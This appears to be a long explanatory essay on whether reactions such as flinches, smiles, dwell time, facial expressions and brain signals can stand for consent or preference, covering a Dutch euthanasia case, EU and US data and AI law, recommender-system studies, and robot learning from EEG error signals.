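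Dutch courts have considered a case in which a patient's movements conflicted with her written request for euthanasia. In 2016, a nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, who had earlier written that she wanted euthanasia if dementia forced her into a home. A later version made the request depend on her own judgment that the time had come. In the home, she sometimes said that she wanted to die and at other times that it was too soon. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. During the procedure, the woman drew back and later tried to get up, and her relatives held her while the doctor finished.

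When the patient moved, she may have been objecting, reacting to the needle, or trying to leave without understanding what was happening. A regional review committee thought the movement might have been a sign that she didn't want the injection, and criticized the doctor for not stopping to consider this. Prosecutors charged the doctor, but a court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019. In April 2020, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal and overturned a disciplinary warning against her. It ruled that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient whose dementia is too advanced for her to confirm it. It also said that a patient's behavior or words can rule out euthanasia, for instance by showing that her condition isn't the one she had in mind when she wrote the request.

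The English rule on research would have required the doctor to stop, since the woman at least appeared to object. The courts had reason to approach euthanasia differently, because the doctor was trying to carry out the patient's own request, and a rule that any movement cancels such a request might make it impossible to honor. But her death could not be undone, and the document left room for doubt about what she wanted. Those are strong reasons to pause when a patient draws back, even if pausing doesn't settle what the movement meant.

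### When the person can say no

Most people who use AI systems can refuse in words, so they don't depend on others to recognize their resistance. A dental patient who has agreed to an injection may flinch at the needle without withdrawing that agreement. Visitors to a haunted house pay to be frightened, and some attractions give them a word to say if they want to leave, so the actors can ignore screams. On both theories of consent, a flinch doesn't withdraw consent, because withdrawing it, like giving it, takes a decision or a communicative act.

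A flinch can still be a good reason to stop and ask. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a care robot is combing someone's hair. Continuing when the person wants it to stop does 20 units of harm, and stopping when they would have liked it to continue does 1. If p is the probability that the person objects, the robot should stop when

20p > 1 − p

which is true whenever p is above about 5%. A flinch that raises the probability of an objection from 2% to 10% is therefore enough, even though the person is probably fine. Now suppose that the robot is deciding whether to try something new, such as cutting the person's hair, and that the two possible mistakes have the same costs. It should go ahead only if the probability that the person would welcome it is above about 95%. A smile that raises this probability from 40% to 57% falls far short.

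In this example, the flinch counts for more than the smile because wrongly continuing is much worse than wrongly stopping, not because flinches are more reliable. When stopping is the worse mistake, the flinch should count for no more than the smile, and perhaps for less. If a user asks an assistant to explain a frightening diagnosis and starts to cry, ending the explanation could leave them without information they need. Someone using an app to overcome a fear of spiders has to see pictures that make them recoil. In both cases, the system should probably slow down and ask whether to continue, but it shouldn't assume that distress means no. A system that dropped every subject that made people wince would also avoid telling them unwelcome truths.

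Reactions should count for more when someone temporarily can't speak or think clearly, perhaps because they are choking, panicking or half asleep, or when they don't speak the system's language. If a user with a full mouth jerks away from a feeding robot, the robot should withdraw the spoon before asking any questions. The lack of a reaction shows much less, because frightened people sometimes freeze. A robot that waits for visible resistance could go on hurting someone who is too scared to move.

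### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats consent much as the communicative view does. It requires a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's wishes, expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. SCL's *European Data Protection Board* describes how the board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, applied this definition in its 2020 guidelines: scrolling or swiping through a web page can never count as consent. The guidelines, quoted in Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board updates guidelines on GDPR consent*, require companies to make sure that people can distinguish the act of consenting from other actions. Scrolling does not meet this requirement because people scroll to read a page whether or not they have thought about their data.

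The guidelines allow consent by physical gesture. According to SST Law's *Data Protection*, people may be able to consent by waving at a smart camera or turning a phone in a figure eight. The camera could also record a smile, but only the wave could be consent, because the person makes it in order to agree. An involuntary smile would also fail the requirement that people can freely refuse.

A company doesn't always need consent to use personal data. The GDPR lists other legal grounds, including the company's "legitimate interests" where the person's own interests and rights don't outweigh them. It has stricter rules for some kinds of data, such as health data and biometric data used to identify someone. A developer might be able to process a recording of a laugh lawfully without the user's consent, but that wouldn't mean the user had approved of the joke.

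EU governments want to make it easier to use personal data for AI. On October 21, 2026, they agreed a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR and other laws, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. According to the privacy campaign group noyb, a proposed Article 88bis would generally treat companies as having an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, so they would not need to ask for consent. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls this "digital expropriation". People would keep the GDPR's existing right to object in certain cases, which noyb considers too weak.

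The Council's text is not law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next and that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. On November 17, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. If Article 88bis passes as noyb describes it, developers could find it easier to collect reactions in Europe, but they would have no better reason to treat a reaction as approval.

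### The EU's rules on emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act regulates systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to infer people's emotions or intentions. Since February 2025, it has banned the use of AI to infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employee's agreement doesn't lift the ban. The act's preamble mentions the imbalance of power in these settings and doubts about the science, because emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. Barrett and colleagues raised similar objections to the science.

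The definition of emotion recognition depends on what a system infers. The preamble counts amusement and satisfaction as emotions, but not pain or fatigue. It also excludes merely detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The office doors in Beijing that opened when someone smiled might therefore be lawful in Europe if they only detected the smile. A developer could try the same argument for an assistant that uses the sound of laughter as a reward signal without labeling anyone as amused. If regulators accepted it, such an assistant could learn from its users' laughter to tell cruel jokes and still fall outside the emotion-recognition rules, although the GDPR would still apply.

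Outside work and education, the AI Act requires organizations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, with some exceptions for law enforcement. The act doesn't itself require those people's consent. It generally classes permitted emotion-recognition systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponing these high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 but leaving the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the existing bans remain in force and that the transparency duties generally apply from August 2, 2026. An assistant in Europe that infers amusement from a user's voice must therefore already come with a notice, but its developers have another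 year before the high-risk rules apply.

Since December 2, 2026, the amendment has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, so a company couldn't establish it by showing that the person smiled at the picture.

### Neural data in the United States and Chile

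At least four US states have passed laws that specifically protect data from the nervous system: Colorado and California in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. Colorado generally requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, but it counts neural data as sensitive only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. A headset that detected error-related potentials just to correct a robot might therefore fall outside the neural-data rule. California has no such limit, but it gives people a right to restrict certain uses of their neural data and doesn't generally require companies to get consent first.

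California's law covers measurements of the brain and the peripheral nerves, while Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. California's law excludes information that a company infers from non-neural data. It therefore wouldn't cover a guess about someone's mood from a webcam, even if the guess were more accurate than a recording of brain activity. Other privacy rules may still cover the webcam recording.

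Under privacy laws in Colorado, California and Connecticut, hovering over, muting, pausing or closing a piece of content is not consent. Someone who pauses a video to look more closely has acted voluntarily without agreeing to anything about their data.

In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then sued Emotiv, an American company whose headset had recorded his brain signals. Emotiv said that it had his consent and could keep anonymized data for research. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data. It held that research requires a person's specific, express consent, which a company can't infer from other permissions a customer gave to use the device.

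## Dwell time and preference in recommender systems

A platform can learn from how long someone watches a video without treating that time as consent. When someone watches a street fight for 40 seconds, the app can predict that they would watch another and move similar videos up their feed. The viewer may have enjoyed the fight, or may have been appalled and slow to look away. The dwell time is the same in both cases, so a feed that ranks by dwell time will offer the viewer more fights either way.

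### How platforms came to measure time

A platform could instead ask people what they think of each video, but few people rate anything. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than recorded behavior. They cite a 2018 report that tens of thousands of people opted in to Facebook's surveys each week, when the platform had more than two billion users. However, a platform can record viewing time for everyone who opens a video, including people who have never pressed a like button.

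Clicks are plentiful, but a misleading title can get a click from someone who leaves seconds later. So in 2012, YouTube began to favor videos that kept people watching over videos that merely attracted views. Watch time is harder to get by misleading people, because the viewer has to stay. But a long video can get more watch time than a short one that people liked better, and some users hurry past videos they enjoy so that their feed doesn't fill up with similar ones.

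Large platforms usually combine several predictions about what a user will do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet, retweet it or stay on it for at least two minutes. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that TikTok's formula was a weighted average of how long someone would probably watch a video and how likely they were to like it or comment on it.

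Writing a comment usually takes some thought, while letting a video play may take none. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (*Automating Automaticity*, 2023) surveyed 576 adults about their online behavior and found that respondents considered some actions much more carefully than others. The researchers took TikTok's simple average as a sign that the company had paid no particular attention to this difference.

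### Two selves and a bowl of chips

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. A well-meaning host who considers only how much the guest ate could make things worse. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the platform is also well-meaning, so any harm in their model comes from misreading behavior rather than chasing advertising revenue.

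The model divides a user into two selves. The reflective self judges how much is worth watching, while the impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The user watches items one at a time. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self is still interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.

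If the reflective self were in sole control, the user would watch a first item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of items is

1 + q + q² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − q)

Each item brings a net gain of v − W, so the user can expect to gain (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) from a session. As long as v stays the same and is greater than W, longer sessions leave the user better off, and a platform that tries to lengthen them is helping the user.

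But the impulsive self acts faster. After any item, there is a probability p that it moves on to the next one before the reflective self can intervene. This makes no difference while the reflective self wants to continue anyway. Once it has had enough, though, the user watches one extra item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on:

p + p² + p³ + … = p ÷ (1 − p)

Each extra item costs the user W and brings nothing in return, so the expected loss is pW ÷ (1 − p). Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Putting the two parts of the session together gives the user's expected utility, U, and the expected number of items, T:

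U = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

T = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app, knowing how sessions tend to go. If U would be negative, the user stays away, and both U and T are zero.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. When p is 0, the user watches 10 items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens if the platform then makes its content more moreish without making it better.

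| p | Expected items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

When p reaches 10/11, the session has doubled in length and the user gains nothing from it. If p rises further, the user quits. A platform that tracked only session length would have seen steady improvement until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often among the heaviest users, which fits this pattern.

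### Why session length can't settle the matter

Session length could also have doubled for a good reason. If p stays at zero and q rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the expected session again grows from 10 items to 20, but the user's utility also rises from 10 to 20. The platform sees the same increase in average session length whether the user's utility doubles or the user gains nothing.

Looking at the full distribution of session lengths instead of the average wouldn't help, because swapping the values of p and q in this model leaves the distribution unchanged. If each item is worth 6 and W is still 1, then with q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the expected session length is 11 items and the user's expected utility is 49. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the distribution of session lengths is the same, but expected utility is only 1.

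Even a viewer with perfect self-control (p = 0) can spend more time on a platform and benefit less from it. Suppose a platform replaces a clear cooking video with a slow series on the same recipe. The viewer needs more videos to learn the dish, so q rises from 0.9 to 0.95, but the average value of each video falls from 2 to 1.3. The viewer then watches 20 videos instead of 10 and gains 6 instead of 10.

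Still, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that maximizing session length comes close to maximizing users' utility if none of the content strongly tempts them to keep consuming more and all of it is about equally valuable. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

In many cases, the content that is hardest to stop watching is also somewhat better. Suppose that v is 2 + 0.4p, with W and q as in the table. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the session grows from 10 items to 11, and utility also rises from 10 to 11. As p rises further, the session grows to almost 24 items while utility falls to zero. A platform that tested small increases in p from 0 would correctly find that longer sessions went with happier users, and might then keep raising p long after this had stopped being true.

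To find out whether long sessions reflect preference, a platform needs information besides dwell time. It could ask people after a session whether the time was well spent, and check whether they rate longer sessions lower. It could also count visitors, since longer sessions among fewer people would suggest moreish content. Or it could suggest a break during a session. People who are still interested will probably continue, and those who had stopped caring get a chance to leave. Later work uses survey answers to correct dwell time.

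The model counts only what the reflective self values. Kleinberg and colleagues assume this and don't try to prove it. Someone who thinks welfare consists of feelings could reply that the extra items may be fun. If each gave the user 1 unit of pleasure, that would make up for the lost time, and the long session would do no harm. But people may also keep watching things they don't enjoy. The model also assumes people know roughly what a visit will be worth to them. Users who underestimate p could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off, and the platform wouldn't even see them quit.

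### Asking people about their feeds

The model shows only that time and considered preference can diverge. To find out whether they did on Twitter, Milli and colleagues studied 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

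People choose which accounts to follow, so the chronological tweets partly reflect a deliberate decision. Participants liked the algorithm's selection only slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. But Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, likewise found that engagement rose when they moved users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks in 2023. Anyone judging the two feeds by time alone would therefore have clearly favored the algorithmic one, although users liked it only slightly more overall and liked its political tweets less.

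The tweets the algorithm selected were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Readers said these tweets made them angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier. The tweets were therefore more likely to provoke some emotional reaction, which could help explain why people stayed.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by picking the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's choices. A feed based on stated preferences could therefore show people fewer tweets from their political opponents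 without reducing the attacks they see on those opponents.

The researchers could avoid this by choosing tweets without hostility toward the other side whenever a participant had given several tweets the same rating. This tie-breaking rule greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. However, the rule was the researchers' choice rather than the participants', so a platform that adopted it would have to defend it on grounds other than users' preferences, such as its effects on political debate.

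The simulated feed has limits as evidence. It had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, and few of them may have been civil tweets from the other side. The participants' answers were deliberate, but people judging twenty tweets in a row may not reflect much on any of them.

### Snap choices and group favoritism

Agan and colleagues were more optimistic about what people say they want. They suspected that people favor their own group more when they act quickly, and that algorithms trained on quick behavior pick up a bias the users wouldn't endorse. In a laboratory experiment, 981 participants each chose four movies from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation carried a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a fast-moving countdown, while others had fifteen minutes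 and a slow one. The rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if its recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for those with more time.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, was less clear. Neither the rushed men nor the others showed a statistically significant preference for their own group, and the estimated preference was slightly smaller for the rushed men. Yet an algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher than the rest, compared with 1.9 places for one trained on the slower choices. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many decisions, so it can detect a weak pattern and then magnify it by turning small differences into ranks. This may well be right, but the experiment doesn't confirm that rushing made people's own choices more biased.

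They also audited Facebook. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens with interviewers, who recorded the first 60 posts in each person's News Feed and asked how much the person wanted to see each post from a friend or other individual. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, the feed placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. The users' own ratings showed no significant preference by race. A study of 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, found a similar gap of 1.11 places.

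The researchers detected no such bias in either country in People You May Know, the Facebook feature that suggests new friends. In a separate survey, people said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about interacting with a post. This fits the idea that deliberate behavior gives an algorithm less bias to learn. But the two algorithms differ in other ways, which the researchers couldn't inspect. The researchers also measured preferences differently for friend suggestions, asking how familiar the suggested person was rather than how much the user wanted to add them.

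Agan and colleagues found that feeds favored people's own race or religion more than their stated preferences did, whereas the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences contained less content from the other political side. These results may be compatible, because people may be ashamed of favoring their own race but content to favor their own party. If so, ranking by considered judgment would reduce some kinds of favoritism and strengthen others, depending on which ones people are willing to defend.

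### Hiding toxic posts

Researchers can also test what engagement reveals by removing something that holds people's attention and seeing what they lose. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of these users. The researchers defined toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and used software to estimate what fraction of readers would call a post or comment toxic. The extension hid anything with an estimate above 0.3, which was 7% of posts and comments.

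People in this group spent 9% less time on Facebook, or about 1.3 minutes a day, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They also opened the comments under posts 24% less often on Facebook and 13% less often on Twitter. But the researchers found no strong evidence that people posted, shared or reacted less. Toxic posts seem to have led people to read more without expressing much more approval, possibly because other users can see who liked a post but not who opened its comments.

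If engagement measured preference, these people would have been worse off without the toxic posts. To test this, the researchers showed posts to another 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments, even though they earned nothing for doing so. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts in future. There was some evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. For a post with swearing, the researchers found no significant difference, and people thought it more entertaining than a milder version. People can therefore be curious about posts they would rather avoid as well as posts they don't mind.

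*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks without most toxic posts, users' symptoms of anxiety and depression had worsened by 0.15 standard deviations relative to those of users who still saw them. The share with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher, and loneliness had also increased. Hiding the same proportion of other posts at random had no such effect.

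The researchers suspect that hiding toxic posts cut people off from their friends and political allies. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers, as opposed to celebrities and organizations. Someone may dislike a bitter argument between two friends and still want to know about it. If so, the time they spend reading it reflects something that matters to them, which they might not mention in a survey asking whether they want more posts like it. This is one of the better reasons for a platform to keep dwell time as evidence even when it conflicts with what people say they want.

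### Recommending what people wish they wanted

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared two recommenders. First, 898 people said how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to read it. The researchers used these answers to train models to predict both kinds of preference. Another 6,488 people then said which of 42 articles they were inclined to read or save for later. Each received one recommendation from the other ten articles, chosen by their predicted actual preference, by their predicted ideal preference, or at random.

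The comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. The model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, while the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend an article with personal finance tips. Of the people who received an actual-preference recommendation, 52% chose to read the article, compared with 40% of those who received an ideal-preference recommendation. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, even if they had chosen not to. On a seven-point scale, people enjoyed the actual-preference articles more (4.02 versus 3.52). But they felt that the ideal-preference articles had left them better off (3.91 versus 3.20), and they were more likely to think that reading them was time well spent.

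In this case, people wanted and liked the scandal article more but approved more of the other one. A platform that replaced clicks with an accurate measure of enjoyment, perhaps based on smiles, would still have recommended the scandal. Whether that would be a mistake depends partly on whether a good life is simply an enjoyable one.

People who had just read finance tips may have felt better off without becoming better at managing money, and the experiment didn't follow them to find out. People asked what they would ideally read may also give an answer that sounds respectable. The models learned from people's stated inclinations, so the results apply to dwell time only if dwell time tracks actual preference in a similar way.

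The random recommendations did worse than both other kinds on every measure, including whether people felt better off. Knowing what people actually want to read is therefore useful even when designing a recommender to serve their ideals.

### Alternative feeds over weeks and months

In the experiments with tweets and news articles, people judged a small selection once. Researchers have since tested whole feeds over longer periods. A team led by William Brady randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds it had built, for the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, like the feeds of X and Meta, and another was chronological. The third limited the influence of people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favored constructive discussion.

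Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports the team's main results, published in *Nature* in 2026. The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Users of the third feed saw less toxic content than users of the engagement-based feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. This suggests that ranking by engagement does not simply give people what they like.

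The engagement-based feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, either, but it did lead them to see their network as more hostile to the other party. Bluesky's users lean left, and the experiment lasted only two months, so the results may not carry over to larger platforms.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers recruited 9,386 people who used these sites on a computer and randomly gave most of them one of five alternative feeds for up to six months. One feed moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the new feeds reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes.

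These small changes suggest that a platform can depart from its usual ranking without losing much of its audience. Hostility between supporters of the two parties also fell slightly. But people reported slightly fewer good experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being. A feed designed to improve public debate may be worth having for that reason, but its designers can't assume that users will like it better. As with the tie-breaking rule for tweets, the case for such a feed rests partly on its benefits to other people.

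### How platforms weigh surveys against watch time

Stray and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that platforms still chose posts largely by predicted views, clicks, watch time and other engagement. Many platforms also run surveys. YouTube said in 2021 that it asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trained a model to predict how everyone else would answer. But Milli and colleagues argue that platforms observe stated preferences so rarely that engagement remains the main target.

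An outsider may know that a platform runs surveys without knowing how much the answers affect its rankings. In an invented example, a platform predicts that a user will watch one video for 60 seconds and give it two stars, and watch another for 40 seconds and give it four. If each star counts as much as 5 seconds of viewing, the first video ranks higher, by 70 points to 60. At 15 seconds per star, the second ranks higher, by 100 to 90. At the lower weight, the platform could truthfully say that it takes satisfaction into account, even though the predicted ratings would not have changed which video ranked first.

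A platform funded by advertising has a reason to keep the weight on ideal preferences low, because people who spend less time on it see fewer advertisements. The experiment with toxic posts on Facebook shows how large this loss can be. The platform may recover some of it in the long run, since people who received ideal-preference recommendations were more inclined to use the service again. They were also willing to pay more for it, an average of 2.19 a month compared with 1.84, but a free platform would not collect the difference.

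## Training on faces, gaze and brain signals

Since watch time and surveys are both limited, some researchers have tried to learn from people's facial expressions, gaze or brain signals. These reactions have no fixed meaning, so the researchers usually collect reactions paired with a known correct answer, such as a rating or a game score, and train a model to predict that answer from the reaction.

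### Smiles at sketches

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used webcams to improve Sketch RNN, a model that draws simple pictures of things such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. Software estimated how strongly each viewer's face showed amusement, contentment, surprise, sadness and concentration, compared with that person's average expression.

The researchers used people's ratings to determine which expressions counted as good, rather than assuming that a smile meant approval. In a pilot study, seven people viewed 30 sketches and rated their quality. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41).

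The researchers then recorded the faces of 28 people as they viewed 334 sketches. One new model learned to predict these expressions from the string of numbers that Sketch RNN turns into a drawing. Another adjusted the numbers to raise the predicted amusement and contentment and lower the predicted sadness and concentration. The resulting cats had larger, smiling faces and whiskers. In a blind test with 76 people, the new sketches produced more amusement and less sadness. In a second test, 79 people compared sketches in pairs and chose the new ones 2,843 times and the original model's 1,770 times. The second test is better evidence of improvement because people stated a preference.

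The viewers' faces were a noisy signal. People smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings and at themselves in the webcam feed, and one beamed at a scribble. People also looked sadder as they saw more sketches. Seven raters are a small basis for deciding what an expression means, especially in a new setting. A frown of concentration that counts against a sketch might be a good sign in a chess lesson. Jaques and colleagues don't describe asking viewers for consent, although the feed made it obvious that the camera was on.

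### Faces and a game score

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used a game's score as the correct answer when training a neural network to interpret people's reactions. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi move around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to want it to do well. Software tracked their facial muscles and head movements, and the network learned to predict from a short video clip which of the three events had happened. The clip continued past the event because reactions often come late.

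People find this hard too. Six of the researchers watched the recordings alongside a version of the game that disguised the objects, and tried to rank the three events by value. Five did better than chance, but only one by a statistically significant margin. The network also did better than chance on recordings of the same viewers that it hadn't trained on. The researchers then let the taxi learn from the faces of ten new people as they watched it. In nine of the ten sessions, it outscored a taxi that moved at random.

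The network's only input was the viewer's face and head movements, so the researchers could try it on a different task. Fourteen of the original viewers watched a robot arm that earned 2 points for putting a can in a recycling bin and lost 1 for putting in anything else. The researchers ranked eight of the arm's performances by the network's estimates of how positive the viewers' reactions were. This ranking agreed fairly well with the true scores, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing would average 0.

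The arm followed preset movements and did not learn from the viewers' faces. The viewers' pay again depended on the arm's earnings, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a viewer wants something the score leaves out, such as a quieter robot.

The participants consented to the recording, and the researchers debriefed them afterward. But beforehand, Cui and colleagues told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, because they didn't want people to make faces to influence the robot. This helped keep the reactions spontaneous, but also meant that people agreed without knowing what their faces would be used for. The researchers warn that others could apply the method without any consent, for instance to make political messages more persuasive.

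### Adding a brain signal to a task reward

A robot rewarded only for finishing its task may take a very long time to finish it for the first time. An observer might notice a bad move much earlier, so several groups have used error-related potentials to reward or penalize individual moves. Suzie Kim of Korea University and her colleagues tried this in 2025 in two experiments with simulated robot arms, both using scalp recordings of the same twelve people from a public dataset.

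In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a robot arm had to pick up a red can and move it past a lemon, a cereal box and other obstacles. A decoder, a model trained to recognize error-related potentials, estimated the probability p that a person had perceived an error. For most people, it was right between 70% and 90% of the time. The researchers multiplied 1 − p by a weight and added the result to the task reward, which covered only success and collisions. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, while an arm with only the task reward never succeeded. A third arm, which also earned rewards for staying close to an ideal path, succeeded in 54% of attempts.

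The follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, combined the rewards in a slightly different way:

r = r_task + α × (0.5 − p)

Here r_task is the task reward and α is the weight on the brain signal. When α is 0.3, an action with a 90% estimated chance of seeming like an error lowers the arm's reward by 0.12, a 10% chance raises it by 0.12, and a 50% chance leaves it unchanged. The researchers compared five values of α with the task reward alone.

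| Weight (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

The arm succeeded most often with a weight of 0.3. With this weight, it learned faster than with the task reward alone for nearly every one of the twelve people's recordings. But the success rates had standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The researchers also list fewer collisions as a benefit of small and moderate weights, although the arm collided more often at 0.1 and 0.2 than without the brain signal.

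At a weight of 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions and the fewest successes. The researchers think it became too cautious because the high weight amplified decoding errors. The formula may also have contributed, since it gives a small reward for any action that doesn't seem like an error, even one that brings the can no closer to its goal.

In the first experiment, the best of three weights was 0.7, so a developer can't simply copy the best weight from one system to another. In both experiments, the researchers identified the best weight by measuring how well the arm performed its task. The observers had no say in how much their brain responses would count.

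### Recordings of a different robot

Ehrlich and Cheng (2018) had recorded the twelve people's EEG with another robot, in *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, so the participants never watched either arm. According to a review, *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction*, they pressed a key to guess whether a humanoid robot would move its head left, right or up, and the robot then moved at random. An "error" was a movement that didn't match the guess. Ehrlich and Cheng's own decoder had an accuracy of 69%.

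Kim and her colleagues replayed these recordings while the simulated arms moved, but they don't explain how they matched recordings to movements. If they played a recording of a wrong guess whenever the arm did something bad, they had already decided which movements were bad, and the brain signal was a noisy copy of that decision. If they matched the recordings at random, the signal contained no information about the arm. Their results therefore suggest that an arm can learn from a noisy error signal, but not that people watching the arm would produce one.

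*Aligning Humans and Robots* also attributes the arm's less direct routes to a human preference for keeping clear of obstacles. Many people probably have this preference, but the researchers didn't measure it in these twelve people. They judged the arm by its success and its distance from an ideal path. Neither paper discusses whether the twelve people agreed to this use of their recordings.

Other studies have used live observers. In *Correcting robot mistakes in real time using EEG signals*, a robot sorting objects switched its choice when an observer's brain response indicated a mistake. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, a robot learned which action to perform for each of a person's gestures, using the person's error-related potentials as its reward. The researchers had first trained the decoder for these brain signals on people watching staged scenes in which the robot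 did the wrong thing 11% of the time.

*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed thirteen laboratory studies. Average decoding accuracy ranged from 54% to 87%. In most of the studies, researchers deliberately made the robot err in 20% to 35% of trials. A robot in everyday use would presumably err less often, so a larger share of the decoder's alarms would be false. As a hypothetical example, suppose a decoder detects 80% of errors and raises a false alarm for 20% of correct actions. If 30% of the robot's actions are errors, 63% of the alarms are right, but that share falls to 17% if only 5% of the actions are errors.

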